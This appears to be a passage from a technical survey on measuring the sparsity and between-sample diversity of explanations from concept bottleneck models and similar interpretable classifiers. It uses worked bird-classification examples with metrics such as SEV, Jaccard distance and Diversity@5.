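For the five concepts of the gull and thrush model, the Gini index is 0.72 for x1, 0.70 for x2 and 0.50 for x3. The order is sensible, but the values depend on the size of the vocabulary. If the model had 95 more concepts that contributed nothing, the index for x3 would rise from 0.50 to 0.975, although a reader would see the same explanation. An explanation with 50 equal contributions in a vocabulary of 5,000 concepts scores 0.99. Larger vocabularies therefore tend to raise the index, so it is only safe for comparing explanations from the same model.

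Entropy does not have this problem. Divide each absolute contribution by the total to get its share p_j, and then:

entropy = −Σ_j p_j × log₂ p_j

Concepts with zero contribution don't affect the sum. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of concepts, which equals n when n concepts contribute equally. This number is 1.65 for x1, 1.75 for x2 and 2.83 for x3. Entropy needs no threshold or coverage level, but an effective number such as 1.65 is harder to picture than a count. A dominant concept can also keep the effective number low even when many other concepts make small contributions.

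### The Sparse Explanation Value

All these measures describe how a class score is made up. The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) is instead the number of features that have to change before the prediction does. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, defined it for classifiers with two classes. Its calculation needs a reference, which is a typical case that the model puts in the other class. There are two versions:

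- **SEV−** is the smallest number of features of the case that one must set to the reference's values to change the prediction.
- **SEV+** is the smallest number of features one must copy from the case into the reference to give the reference the same prediction as the case.

Their example is a model that rates the risk of lending to someone.

| | Housing | Loan | Education | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
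| Applicant | rent | over $10,000 | high school | high |
| Reference | mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | bachelor's degree | low |
| Reference with the applicant's loan | mortgage | over $10,000 | bachelor's degree | high |
| Applicant with the reference's housing and loan | mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | high school | low |

Giving the reference the applicant's large loan is enough to make it high-risk, so SEV+ is 1. No single change makes the applicant low-risk, but changing the loan and either the housing or the education does, so SEV− is 2.

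The gull and thrush model shows how SEV differs from NCC. The reference here is a typical thrush, which has a score of 1 for pale breast, spotted belly and long tail and 0 for the other two concepts. Its gull score is 1 and its thrush score is 4.

| Image | Lead of gull over thrush | Count at τ=0.95 | SEV− | SEV+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| x3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

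For x2, changing the score for spotted belly from 0 to 1 is enough to make the model choose thrush. Spotted belly is not in the list of contributions to gull, so SEV− can reveal a reason that the list omits, which is that the bird has no spots. But SEV− also favors close decisions, since x2 has the lowest value only because the model nearly chose thrush. SEV+ ranks x2 last because its evidence for gull is weak and the reference needs three changes before the model chooses gull.

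For a linear final layer with two classes, SEV− is easy to compute. Each change reduces the predicted class's lead by a fixed amount, so one can apply the changes in order, starting with the largest reduction. Other kinds of model require a search through combinations of features. Sun and colleagues tested SEV on tables of financial, medical and criminal records, not on concept scores from images.

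They found that decisions can be sparse even when the model is not. On a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, four standard kinds of model had an average SEV+ of 1.00 to 1.10 and an average SEV− of 1.29 to 1.74. Schrodi and his co-authors observed the reverse in CBMs, whose classes were sparse while each decision involved thousands of concepts. But much of the contrast comes from how sparsity is defined, because a feature can affect a score without being able to change the prediction.

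Sun and colleagues also trained models to have a low SEV, and on an income dataset they reduced it to 1 for every case with almost no loss of accuracy. This may not make the explanations more informative. In another experiment, they used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and did not allow explanations to use age or sex. Training reduced the average SEV− from 3.20 to 1.28, but it did so by making the explanations more alike, and nearly all of them then relied on the number of prior offences.

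SEV also depends on the reference. In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun, Wang and Rudin computed it in four ways for one credit applicant and got 3, 2, 3 and 1. The value of 1 came from a method for decision trees, so the model may also have been different. They also point out that a sparse explanation can be unrealistic. For example, the explanation could be that a 21-year-old would get a different decision with a credit history of 15 years instead of three, but nobody's credit history starts at age six. With concept scores, a reference could similarly produce a combination of concepts that no bird has.

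### Where the measures disagree

Two invented explanations illustrate the differences. Each comes from a model with 100 concepts and has contributions that add up to 100. Explanation A has one contribution of 90 and twenty of 0.5. Explanation B has five contributions of 20. For SEV−, suppose that the rival class always scores 30 and that setting a concept to its reference value removes its contribution.

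| Measure | A | B | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero contributions | 21 | 5 | B |
| Count at τ=0.95 | 11 | 5 | B |
| Count at τ=0.8 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Concepts to reach 0.9 of the class score | 1 | 5 | A |
| Contributions above 0.1 | 21 | 5 | B |
| Contributions above 1 | 1 | 5 | A |
| Gini index (higher is simpler) | 0.969 | 0.950 | A |
| Effective number from entropy | 1.9 | 5 | A |
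| SEV− | 1 | 4 | A |

Which explanation is simpler depends on whether the reader can ignore the twenty small contributions in A. For most purposes they probably can, since together these make up only a tenth of the total. An auditor looking for a concept that should not be there, such as a hospital's logo in an x-ray, might want to see every one.

Such tails raise NCC at τ=0.95 but are largely left out at τ=0.8. Reporting both counts would show whether a high count comes from several important concepts or from many minor ones. Of the measures in the table, NCC is the easiest to relate to what people read, because it counts concepts and doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. SEV is also useful when people want to know what would change the decision.

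### Whether to count missing concepts

M-CBM's explanations of single images put "NOT" in front of a concept whose centred score is negative, and such a concept can count for or against the class. (In the diagrams of class weights, De Santis and colleagues use "NOT" for a negative weight, which is a different thing.)

NCC uses absolute contributions, so it counts missing concepts like any others. Leaving them out would misstate how the model reached its decision, because they are part of the sum. A concept's absence can also be sensible evidence. For example, M-CBM's explanation for a melanoma includes "NOT uniform light-to-medium brown pigmentation with smooth, regular borders", with a contribution of +1.03. A doctor might well give the same reason for doubting that the lesion was an ordinary mole.

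But a short list of missing concepts can be almost useless. For a photograph of a great grey shrike (a black, white and grey songbird), the modified VLG-CBM listed these five concepts first:

| Concept | Contribution |
|---|---|
| NOT red shoulders | +1.80 |
| NOT stocky body | +1.35 |
| NOT large black spider | +0.88 |
| NOT small blue green body | +0.77 |
| long black and white tail | +0.60 |

The four missing concepts account for 89% of these contributions. A reader can easily confirm that the bird is not a large black spider, but this is true of every bird in the dataset. For the same photograph, M-CBM's largest contributions were "black mask across eyes", "gray body with white underparts" and "white wingbars on gray wings". A reader can look for all three in the picture.

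LF-CBM's explanation for the melanoma, which it misclassified as a vascular lesion, was even more extreme. All five concepts it listed were absent ones, starting with "NOT dryness or scaling" and "NOT hair follicles". Three of them cover 95% of the total, so the explanation would count as concise under NCC, although it doesn't name anything in the image.

"NOT" can also mislead people who take it literally. In the centred version of x1, webbed feet has a score of −0.33 and would appear as "NOT webbed feet". Its original score was 1, so the model did detect webbed feet, but less strongly than in the average image. "Less webbed feet than usual" would be more accurate, though awkward.

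How much an absent concept contributes depends partly on which value counts as zero. In the original gull and thrush model, an absent concept has a score of 0 and contributes nothing. Centring makes the absence of pale breast the main contributor in x1, even though the class scores stay the same. SEV does not depend on centring, because it compares each score with a stated reference.

The safest approach is probably to include missing concepts in the main count and also report their number and share of the total. This would distinguish two models with an NCC of 5 if one's explanations relied on concepts present in the image and the other's on concepts absent from it. Contributions for and against the class should also be reported separately. The shrike explanation ends with a combined +0.85 for the other 530 concepts, which could be the sum of a few small contributions or what remains after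 much larger positive and negative ones cancel.

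## Measuring how explanations differ from one sample to the next

If a model gives the same short explanation for every photograph of a gull, that explanation describes the class, even though it looks local. Diversity measures are meant to detect this fault.

### The spread of each concept's effect

Moreira and colleagues looked for the fault in DiConStruct, which explains a two-class classifier by training a second model to imitate it. For every input and every concept, they calculate how much the predicted probability would change if the concept were present, or if it were absent. They call this change the total concept effect (TCE). It lies between −1 and 1 and does the job that a contribution does in a CBM. Their diversity measure is the variance of the effects across samples, averaged over the concepts:

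D(a) = (1 / (K × M)) × Σ_k Σ_i (TCE_ik(a) − μ_k(a))²

K is the number of concepts and M the number of samples. The setting a is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and μ_k(a) is the average effect of concept k over all samples. An explainer that gives every sample the same effects scores 0.

Moreira and his co-authors compared two explainers of a neural network that detects fraudulent online purchases. Both imitated the network with an average error below 0.1 and predicted the concepts with more than 73% accuracy. One had a D(0) of 0.04, and its effects for each concept clustered around a single value, while the other had a D(0) of 0.23 and effects ranging from −1 to 1. They conclude that some explainers give "very rigid attributions that are close to global explanations". Measuring only accuracy and fidelity would not have revealed which explainer did this.

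The square root of each score gives an effect's typical distance from its concept's average, which is 0.2 for the first explainer and 0.48 for the second. Effects spread evenly between −1 and 1 would score 0.33, and a completely fixed explanation would score 0. The first explainer's score of 0.04 is therefore low, but its explanations still vary somewhat between samples.

The next table gives average scores on test data for three kinds of explainer. The bird classifier predicts whether a CUB photograph shows a warbler.

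| Explainer | Birds, D(0) | Birds, D(1) | Fraud, D(0) | Fraud, D(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, same weights for every sample | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| DiConStruct, weights that vary by sample | 0.121 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.331 |
| CBM | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Explanations varied more when the weights could vary, and the CBM scored about the same as the version with fixed weights. The scores in the table also depend on the setting. On the fraud data, the version with varying weights scored nearly four times as high for "present" as for "absent", so a paper that gives only one figure should state which setting it used.

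The measure depends on the size of the effects as well as their variety. Halving every effect would cut the score to a quarter, even though each concept would keep the same share of the explanation. The CBM may therefore score low partly because each of its concepts has little effect on its own. The version with varying weights receives the black box's output as an input, so some of its diversity could come from the answer it is explaining rather than from the concepts in the sample, which could raise its score.

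The same formula gives 1.78 for the contributions in the gull example if we count only the three concepts used for gull, and 1.07 if we include the two that contribute nothing. Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply either figure by 100. Effects on a probability avoid this scaling problem because their scale is fixed, but the result still depends on which concepts we count.

### Distances between pairs of explanations

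A more general approach is to compare pairs of explanations, using either their sets of concepts or the contributions themselves, and average the results.

For two sets of concepts, the Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. For two lists of contributions, the cosine distance is 1 minus their cosine similarity, which is:

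cos(u, v) = Σ_j u_j × v_j / (√(Σ_j u_j²) × √(Σ_j v_j²))

The cosine distance between two explanations is 0 when their contributions are in the same proportions, whatever their size. It is 1 when the explanations share no concepts, and it can reach 2 when some contributions are negative.

The contributions of hooked bill, webbed feet and pale breast to gull were (4, 1, 0) in x1, (0, 1, 3) in x2 and (4, 2, 2) in x3. At a coverage level of τ=0.95, the sets are bill and feet for x1, breast and feet for x2, and all three for x3. At τ=0.8, the set for x1 contains only the bill, and the other two sets stay the same.

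| Pair | Jaccard distance, τ=0.95 | Jaccard distance, τ=0.8 | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Lowering τ raises the mean Jaccard distance from 0.44 to 0.67, although the model and its images are unchanged. The whole increase comes from losing one concept, the feet, in one image, x1. The bill supplies exactly 80% of the total in x1, so τ=0.81 would bring the feet back and return the mean to 0.44. Comparing the diversity of two models therefore requires using the same coverage level for both.

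The cosine distance needs no coverage level, but the largest contributions dominate it. It puts x1 and x3 close together because the bill is the main reason in both, even though a quarter of the gull score in x3 comes from pale breast, which is missing from x1. Someone checking the two photographs would probably consider that a real difference. Both distances are worth reporting, since the cosine distance reflects how much each concept counted and the other reflects which concepts a reader sees.

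Centring the concept scores changes both distances but not the variance of the contributions, because it shifts all of a concept's contributions by the same amount. With the centred scores from the previous section, all three images need all three concepts at τ=0.95, so the mean Jaccard distance falls to 0 even though the explanations differ. The mean cosine distance rises to 1.43, because the bill now counts for gull in x1 and against it in x2. The example exaggerates the effect, since the means used for centring come from the same three images. Treating "webbed feet" and "NOT webbed feet" as two different concepts would raise the mean Jaccard distance to 0.8, and is closer to what a reader sees.

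### Pairs within a class and pairs across classes

Explanations differ between classes simply because the final layer has separate weights for each class, so a gull and a thrush get different explanations even if all gulls get the same one.

Averaging over all pairs can hide the fault completely. For example, a model of 200 bird species might explain every photograph of a species with the same three concepts, which no other species shares. Two photographs of the same species then have a Jaccard distance of 0, and two of different species have a distance of 1. If all species are equally common, only about one pair in 200 comes from the same species, so the mean distance over all pairs is 0.995. This is almost the highest possible value, even though the explanations never differ within a species.

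The remedy is to average the distances within each class and then average over the classes. Pooling all the within-class pairs would give common classes more weight, since 100 images make 4,950 pairs and ten images make only 45. The weights of the predicted class determine the explanation, so images should be grouped by predicted class. For example, an image of a gull that the model mistakes for a thrush should be grouped with the thrushes.

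Variance is the sum of a part within classes and a part between them, and the fraud scores above combine the two. In the data that Moreira and colleagues used, 21.6% of the transactions were fraudulent. An explainer that gave one fixed explanation for the fraudulent transactions and another for the rest would score 0.23 if every concept's effect differed by 1.17 between the two explanations. This is probably not what happened, since they describe effects spread over the whole range, but calculating the variance within each class would be an easy way to check.

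Distances across classes are still useful for finding a different fault. LM4CV lists the same five concepts for three different birds, so the Jaccard distance between their explanations is 0. This is worrying because the model has to tell the birds apart.

### Explanation collapse

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) uses the term "explanation collapse" for methods that explain many images in the same way. The paper's method, DeX, explains why a classifier labeled a photograph "private". DeX generates a description of the photograph and extracts tags from the description, such as "woman" or "license". It then removes up to three tags at a time from the numerical representation of the photograph and checks whether the classifier's label changes to "public". A set of tags whose removal changes the label is a possible explanation, and DeX selects three such sets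 per photograph.

To detect collapse, Baia and Cavallaro turn each explanation into a vector with a text encoder, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. They average the vectors for each photograph I to get c̄_I, and then compare the n photographs in pairs:

R = (1 / (n × (n − 1))) × Σ_I Σ_{J≠I} (1 − cos(c̄_I, c̄_J))

The formula for R averages 1 minus the similarity, although the paper introduces R as an average similarity. Baia and Cavallaro confirm that a higher R means greater diversity. A high score for explanation collapse therefore means that the explanations have not collapsed, which is easy to misread in a chart.

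Comparing meanings, unlike comparing sets, can account for synonyms. If one explanation contains "woman" and another "lady", the Jaccard distance treats them as unrelated concepts, whereas a text encoder should place them close together, though how close is uncertain. When Baia and Cavallaro tested a different encoder on synonyms of "car", the average cosine similarity was only 0.35, a distance of 0.65. If the encoder they used for R behaves similarly, a fairly high R could come from different words for the same thing.

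CounTEX, an earlier method, picks concepts from a fixed list. On two collections of photographs, DeX had a higher R than CounTEX, which gave identical or very similar explanations for a large share of the images. DeX's explanations were also shorter, with at most three tags each, while CounTEX often changed more than 50 concepts.

The comparison is not entirely even because CounTEX's R reflects only its top three concepts, so its diversity score and its concept count describe different explanations. DeX takes its tags from a description of each photograph, which almost guarantees that they vary. Baia and Cavallaro also had to write their own version of CounTEX because its code was not public. They did, however, check whether the concepts were in the photographs. About 75% to 77% of DeX's were, compared with 35% and 15% of CounTEX's top three on the two collections, so DeX's explanations did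 not vary merely because it named things at random.

### Explanations that recur

To explain a whole behaviour, such as classifying pictures of cars correctly, Canizales and colleagues instead prefer small sets of concepts that apply to many of the images.

Canizales and colleagues measure recurrence by randomly dividing the images into two groups and listing the K most frequent explanations in each. The score is the number of explanations on both lists divided by the number on at least one, which is 1 minus the Jaccard distance between the lists. If K=5 and the lists share four explanations, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The score compares whole explanations, so "boat, sea" and "boat, sea, wreck" count as completely different. Canizales and colleagues point out that longer explanations tend to score lower for this reason. They found that the most frequent explanations were stable between the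 two groups in most cases.

They also measured coverage, the share of images to which at least one of K chosen explanations applies. For most of the behaviours they studied, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images. For the four behaviours they discuss most fully, the best method for erasing concepts needed at most five. Explanations with one or two concepts generally applied to more images than longer ones.

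"All the images" here means only those whose prediction changed when the researchers erased the entire vocabulary, which leaves out any prediction that the concepts could not account for. One of their search methods also tests every explanation found for any image on all the others. This is a sensible way to find common explanations, but it means that the amount of recurrence found depends partly on how thorough the search is.

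Even with these results, the explanations of individual images may differ, because one image can have many. For correctly classified cars, one search found an average of 43 sufficient sets of concepts per image and another found 548. Two images can share one of these sets and differ in hundreds of others. A CBM, by contrast, produces one list of contributions for each decision. Diversity measures whether the explanations people actually read differ, whereas coverage only measures whether some common explanation exists.

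A collapsed model would score perfectly on both recurrence measures, since one explanation would cover every image and top both lists. Recurrence is more convincing if the explanations do not also apply to other behaviours. Canizales and colleagues tested this by mixing images from several behaviours, and found that each explanation then covered a much smaller share of the images. Ideally, a classifier's explanations would also repeat somewhat within a class and little across classes.

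### Why a diversity score needs a reference level

The easiest way to get a high diversity score is to produce explanations at random. The gull class from the earlier example has nine concepts, three each for flight, water and nest. The photographs are split equally among these three settings, and every explanation lists three concepts. The table compares three ways of choosing those concepts. Near-duplicates are pairs of almost identical photographs.

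| How the concepts are chosen | Mean Jaccard distance | Distance between near-duplicates | Different explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same three every time | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The three for the setting | 0.67 | 0 | 3 |
| Any three of the nine at random | 0.77 | 0.77 | up to 84 |

The explanations that fit the photographs score 0.67 for diversity and the random ones score 0.77, so someone choosing a model by diversity alone would pick the random one.

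The score expected from chance also depends on how long the explanations are. Longer lists overlap more, so if each explanation listed six of the nine concepts at random, the mean distance would be 0.49. A score of 0.6 is above the chance level for lists of six but below it for lists of three. This is another reason to compare models only when their explanations are about equally long.

Two comparisons could provide a reference level. Both are suggestions, not established tests for CBMs.

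One check is whether similar images get similar explanations. A researcher could make near-duplicates by cropping photographs slightly or changing their brightness, or take neighbouring frames from a video. The explanations of near-duplicates should be much closer together than those of two images picked at random from the same class. Existing photographs that look alike would also work, but the researcher should not use the model's own backbone to find them. The concept scores come from the backbone's features, so images that are close in those features will tend to have similar explanations whether or not they look similar to people.

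The other is to shuffle the explanations among the images of a class. This doesn't change the mean distance over all pairs, because the set of explanations is the same. A diversity score therefore can't show that each explanation belongs to its image. But shuffling does change the distances between near-duplicates. In the example, the average for the explanations that fit the setting would rise from 0 to about 0.67, while the average for the random explanations would stay at about 0.77. If these distances don't change, either the explanations are all the same or their differences are unrelated to what the images show.

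When explanations are compared as sets, a small change in one contribution can make near-duplicates look very different. In x1, the bill contributes 4 and the feet 1. If a slight crop reduced the bill's contribution to 3.9, the bill would make up just under 80% of the total, so the explanation at τ=0.8 would also include the feet. The Jaccard distance between the two versions would be 0.5, but the cosine distance would be almost 0, so cosine distance is the safer choice for this test.

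*WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) also addresses the match between explanation and image, but trains for it instead of testing for it afterwards. Its model writes sentences explaining diagnoses from chest x-rays. During training, another network generates an image from each explanation, and the model learns to write explanations whose images resemble the original x-ray in the classifier's features. A sentence that would suit every patient with pneumonia should do poorly. This favours explanations specific to the image, whereas rewarding diversity alone would encourage random ones. Another part of the training makes the sentences resemble a small set of examples annotated by clinicians, sometimes only five per diagnosis, which might make the explanations less varied.

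### Reading sparsity and diversity together

The number of non-zero weights for a class limits how much its explanations can differ. If a class has five non-zero weights and each explanation uses four of those concepts, any two explanations share at least three, so the Jaccard distance between them is at most 0.4. If every explanation uses all five, the distance is 0. A model with a strict limit on NEC may therefore have low diversity because each class has few concepts that could vary between explanations.

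The extreme case is a model with three fixed concepts per class. Its NEC is 3 and no explanation can contain more than three concepts, so it scores very well on sparsity. If each class has its own three concepts, it also scores very well on diversity averaged over all pairs. But when all three concepts matter in every image, the Jaccard distance within each class is 0.

That does not prove that the explanations are class descriptions, because the proportions can still vary. In the example model, the gull class has only three non-zero weights, yet the mean cosine distance between its original explanations is 0.51. If the cosine distance within each class is also close to 0, the model gives nearly the same explanation for every sample in a class.

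Comparing the number of non-zero weights for a class with the number of concepts in each explanation shows how much the explanations could vary, but not whether they do. If a class has nine non-zero weights and its explanations use about three concepts each, the concepts may differ between images. But all the images could also depend on the same three concepts, with six small weights that hardly ever matter. NCC, which De Santis and colleagues designed with varied classes in mind, does not distinguish between these cases, so the within-class distance is useful alongside it.

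How much explanations should differ within a class depends on how varied its images are. Explanations should vary for a class as mixed as ImageNet's pineapples, but they should be nearly the same for photographs of a single product against a white background, so a low diversity score would not be a concern there. A score for each class is therefore more informative than an average over classes, especially alongside a few examples from the lowest-scoring classes.

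There is little evidence on whether sparsity and diversity between samples conflict in practice. DeX did better than CounTEX on both, but the two differ in too many ways for this to settle the question. Two other papers report both properties but define diversity differently. *DiCoFlex* (2025), which looks for changes to an input that would alter a model's decision, achieved more diverse but slightly less sparse explanations, and it measures diversity among several explanations of the same input. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) counts the coefficients above 0.01 in each concept and compares concepts using the Jaccard index. A more direct test would train one CBM at several levels of sparsity and measure the within-class distances at each level, along with the distances expected from random explanations of the same length.

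## Other quantities that papers call diversity

Diversity between samples compares the explanations that one model gives for different images. Many papers use "diversity" to mean something else, and the quickest way to tell is to check what the formula compares.

| Kind of diversity | What the measure compares | What a low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Between samples | One model's explanations of different images | Every image gets the same explanation |
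| Within one explanation | The concepts listed for one image or class | The concepts repeat one another |
| Of the vocabulary | The classes in which each concept is active | Each concept belongs to a single class |
| Among alternatives | Different explanations of the same prediction | All the alternatives give the same reasons |

### Concepts that do not repeat one another

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made diversity a requirement for self-explaining neural networks (SENN), which they proposed in 2018. According to the Q-SENN paper by Norrenbrock and colleagues, a SENN extracts concepts from the input and computes their weighted sum, much like a CBM, except that the weights may vary with the input. The concepts have to preserve the relevant information (fidelity), match something a person would recognise (grounding) and not overlap (diversity). A network could meet all three requirements and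 still give the same explanation for every gull.

The SLDD-Model turned the third requirement into a training objective. It uses an average of at most five features per class, chosen from a total of 50. These features play the part of concepts, but they start without names, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to. Norrenbrock and colleagues build the model in four steps:

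1. They train an ordinary network with an extra term, the feature diversity loss.
2. They select 50 of its 2,048 features with a modified version of GLM-SAGA, the sparse solver. It runs until one new feature enters the solution, keeps that feature and starts again.
3. They run the solver on the 50 features and pick a solution with an average of at most five non-zero weights per class.
4. They freeze those weights and train the rest of the network further, so that the features adapt to the classes they serve.

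With 200 bird species and five features per species, each feature is used for about 20 species on average, so it can't simply detect one of them. On ImageNet, the last step raised the accuracy of the version with 50 features from 44.8% to 72.8%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

### The feature diversity loss

The loss works on feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid over the image with one activation per cell, and the average over the cells is the feature's value. The loss rewards features for being active in different cells. For one image, the calculation is:

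1. Convert each map into shares that add up to 1 with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each activation and divides by the sum.
2. Multiply the shares by the feature's value, divided by the largest value of any feature in the image.
3. Multiply them by the absolute weight of the feature for the predicted class, divided by the square root of the sum of that class's squared weights.
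4. In each cell, keep only the largest result from any feature, and add these up over the cells. The loss is minus this sum.

Training minimises the classification error plus β times this loss, where β sets how much the diversity term counts.

Suppose a grid has four cells and two features with gull weights of 2 and 1. Each feature has an activation of 2 in one cell and 0 in the others, so its shares are 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The two features have the same value, so step 2 changes nothing. Step 3 multiplies the first feature's shares by 0.89 and the second's by 0.45. If one feature responds to the bill and the other to the feet, the larger results in the four cells are 0.64, 0.32, 0.09 and 0.09, and the loss is −1.13. If both respond to the bill, the first feature has the larger result in every cell and the loss is −0.89. Training therefore favours features that respond to different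 places.

Without step 2, a feature that is absent from the image could reduce the loss by picking out a small patch of background.

### Diversity@5

To measure the result, Norrenbrock and colleagues use a simpler version of the same calculation, without steps 2 and 3:

Diversity@k = (1/k) × Σ_cells max(s₁, s₂, …, s_k)

Here s₁ to s_k are the softmax shares in a cell for the k features with the highest weights for the predicted class. The score is 1 if each feature concentrates on a different cell and 1/k if all the maps are identical, so Diversity@5 can't fall below 20%. In the example with two features, the score is 0.81 when their maps peak in different places and 0.50, the minimum, when both peak at the bill.

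The table gives Diversity@5 in percent for finished models with 50 features. The mutual-channel and feature redundancy losses are earlier methods with a similar aim.

| Extra training term | Birds (CUB) | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Mutual-channel loss | 52.3 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Feature redundancy loss | 46.3 | 43.1 | 41.7 |
| Feature diversity loss | 72.6 | 73.9 | 74.8 |

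As the researchers acknowledge, some improvement was to be expected because the loss and the metric are nearly the same formula. Accuracy is a more independent test. On CUB, the loss left the dense network's accuracy unchanged at 86.6%, but with a sparse layer on all 2,048 features, it raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.0% before the final training step. This fits the idea that repetition does the most harm when a class has only five features. The gain was smaller in the finished model with 50 features, from 83.4% to 84.0%.

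Diversity@5 measures where features are active, not what they mean. One feature for the colour of a bird's bill and another for its shape would get a low score because both are active in the same place, even though they describe different things. Two features that both mean "striped wing" would get a high score if one responded to the left wing and the other to the right.

The metric also depends on the scale of the activations. In the example, changing the activations of 2 to 1 would lower the score for separate places from 0.81 to 0.65, and changing them to 4 would raise it to 0.97. A difference between two models can therefore come from stronger activations in the same cells. The published averages leave out classes with fewer than five features.

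### From Q-SENN to QPM and its successors

Q-SENN keeps the diversity loss and the selection of 50 features but simplifies the weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues keep only the largest weights, five per class on average. They set each to +α or −α, where α is the average size of the kept weights, so a feature counts for a class, against it, or not at all. They then train the network further with these weights fixed, compute new weights from the changed features, and repeat.

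Equal weights make it harder for a feature to detect only one class, because a stronger activation raises the scores of all its positively weighted classes by the same amount. To check this, the researchers measured dependence, which is the largest contribution's share of the total absolute contribution. Five equal contributions would give a dependence of 20%.

| Model | Diversity@5, CUB | Diversity@5, ImageNet | Dependence, CUB | Dependence, ImageNet | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, ImageNet |
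|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLDD-Model | 67.2% | 58.8% | 46.9% | 47.3% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 78.1% | 77.2% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 85.9% | 74.3% |

Most of the gain in Diversity@5 comes from the equal weights. Without them, Q-SENN's score on CUB falls to 64.4%, whereas without the repeated rounds it falls only to 70.9%. The SLDD-Model's score of 67.2% is lower than the 72.6% in its original paper, and its accuracy is higher, so the training must have differed. Scores from different papers are not safe to compare even when the metric and dataset have the same names.

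The next model, the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), chooses the features and assigns them to classes in a single optimisation. *CHiQPM* (2025), which describes a successor, sets out the problem. One set of yes-or-no variables, s_d, records whether the model keeps feature d, and another, w_cd, records whether class c uses it. The solver looks for a solution in which classes get the features they correlate with most, the chosen features are unlike one another, and each responds to a small part of the image. The solution also has to satisfy two constraints, here with 50 features and five per class:

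Σ_d s_d = 50

Σ_d w_cd × s_d = 5 for every class c

A simplified example shows how penalizing similarity can change which features are selected. Suppose two of three features are to be selected for the class "gull", and their correlations with the class are 0.9 for "hooked bill", 0.8 for "curved beak" and 0.6 for "webbed feet". The two bill features have the highest total correlation, 1.7. But if their similarity to each other is 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to "webbed feet", subtracting similarity from the total leaves 0.8 for the two bill features and 1.4 for "hooked bill" and "webbed feet".

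The second constraint gives every class exactly five features, so no class can have a long list that NEC doesn't reflect. The assigned weights are all equal and positive, so explanations for the same class can differ only in how active those five features are.

*QPM* (2025) evaluates its features by SID@5, Class-Independence and Contrastiveness. The definition of SID@5 is worth checking before comparing it with Diversity@5. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the same kind of optimisation to visual foundation models (large networks trained for general use). MonoQPM splits features that respond to several unrelated things into separate concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues judge it mainly by how few candidate classes it must list to guarantee including the right one at a set rate.

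### What repetition does to a count of concepts

Five near-synonyms count as five concepts but give the reader only one piece of information. In photograph x1 of the gull example, "hooked bill" contributes 4 and "webbed feet" contributes 1. Suppose the vocabulary also contained "curved beak", "bent bill", "hook-tipped beak" and "downturned bill", and training had split the contribution of 4 equally among all five bill concepts.

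| | One bill concept | Five bill concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gull score | 5 | 5 |
| Concepts needed at τ=0.95 | 2 | 6 |
| Largest contribution | hooked bill, 4 | webbed feet, 1 |
| Dependence | 80% | 20% |
| Different facts about the bird | 2 | 2 |

The longer list takes more time to read and ranks the feet first, although the bill still accounts for 80% of the score. Dependence improves from 80% to 20%, so a model can do well on that measure just by repeating a concept.

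A strict limit on the number of concepts does not solve the problem. If gull could have only five non-zero weights and all five were on concepts about the bill, the explanation would meet the usual target of five but give only one reason. The feet would have no weight. In x2, gull scores higher than thrush only because of the feet, so the model could no longer distinguish the two.

Repetition can also inflate diversity between samples, because the Jaccard distance treats synonyms as unrelated concepts.

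The obvious fix is to merge near-synonyms before counting, but they can be hard to identify. Similar names are a useful clue, though a text encoder may place synonyms far apart. Correlated concept scores are another clue, but different concepts can also have correlated scores. For example, hooked bills and webbed feet tend to occur together because gulls have both. With about five concepts per class, a person can check the lists, at least for a sample of classes. A paper could then report the count before and after merging.

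### How widely the vocabulary is shared between classes

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, call their concepts diverse because some belong to a few classes and others occur in many. Their model breaks an image classifier's internal features into concepts that all classes share. To measure how widely a concept k is shared, they use its label entropy:

H_k = −Σ_l p_k(l) × ln p_k(l)

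Here p_k(l) is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on images of class l. A concept that is active in only one class has an entropy of 0. If the activation is spread evenly, the entropy is 0.69 for two classes, 4.6 for 100, and ln 1,000, or about 6.9, for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of classes. If 90% of the activation falls on one class and 10% on another, the entropy is 0.33 and the effective number is about 1.4.

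In *FaCT*, diversity is the range of entropies across the concept vocabulary, not a high average entropy. The low-entropy concept "fox head" occurs in only two classes, while the high-entropy concept "animal eyes" occurs across many species. Both kinds appear even in the late layers of the networks, and one network has a larger share of high-entropy concepts in an earlier layer.

A very low entropy can mean that the vocabulary consists of class detectors. While working on Q-SENN, Norrenbrock and colleagues fitted sparse layers to two pretrained versions of the same network. One version reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with 1.1 features per class, and the other reached 58% with 4.7. They concluded that the features of the sparser version already detected whole classes and had no conceptual meaning. Its explanation for predicting "modem" would only be that the image looks like a modem.

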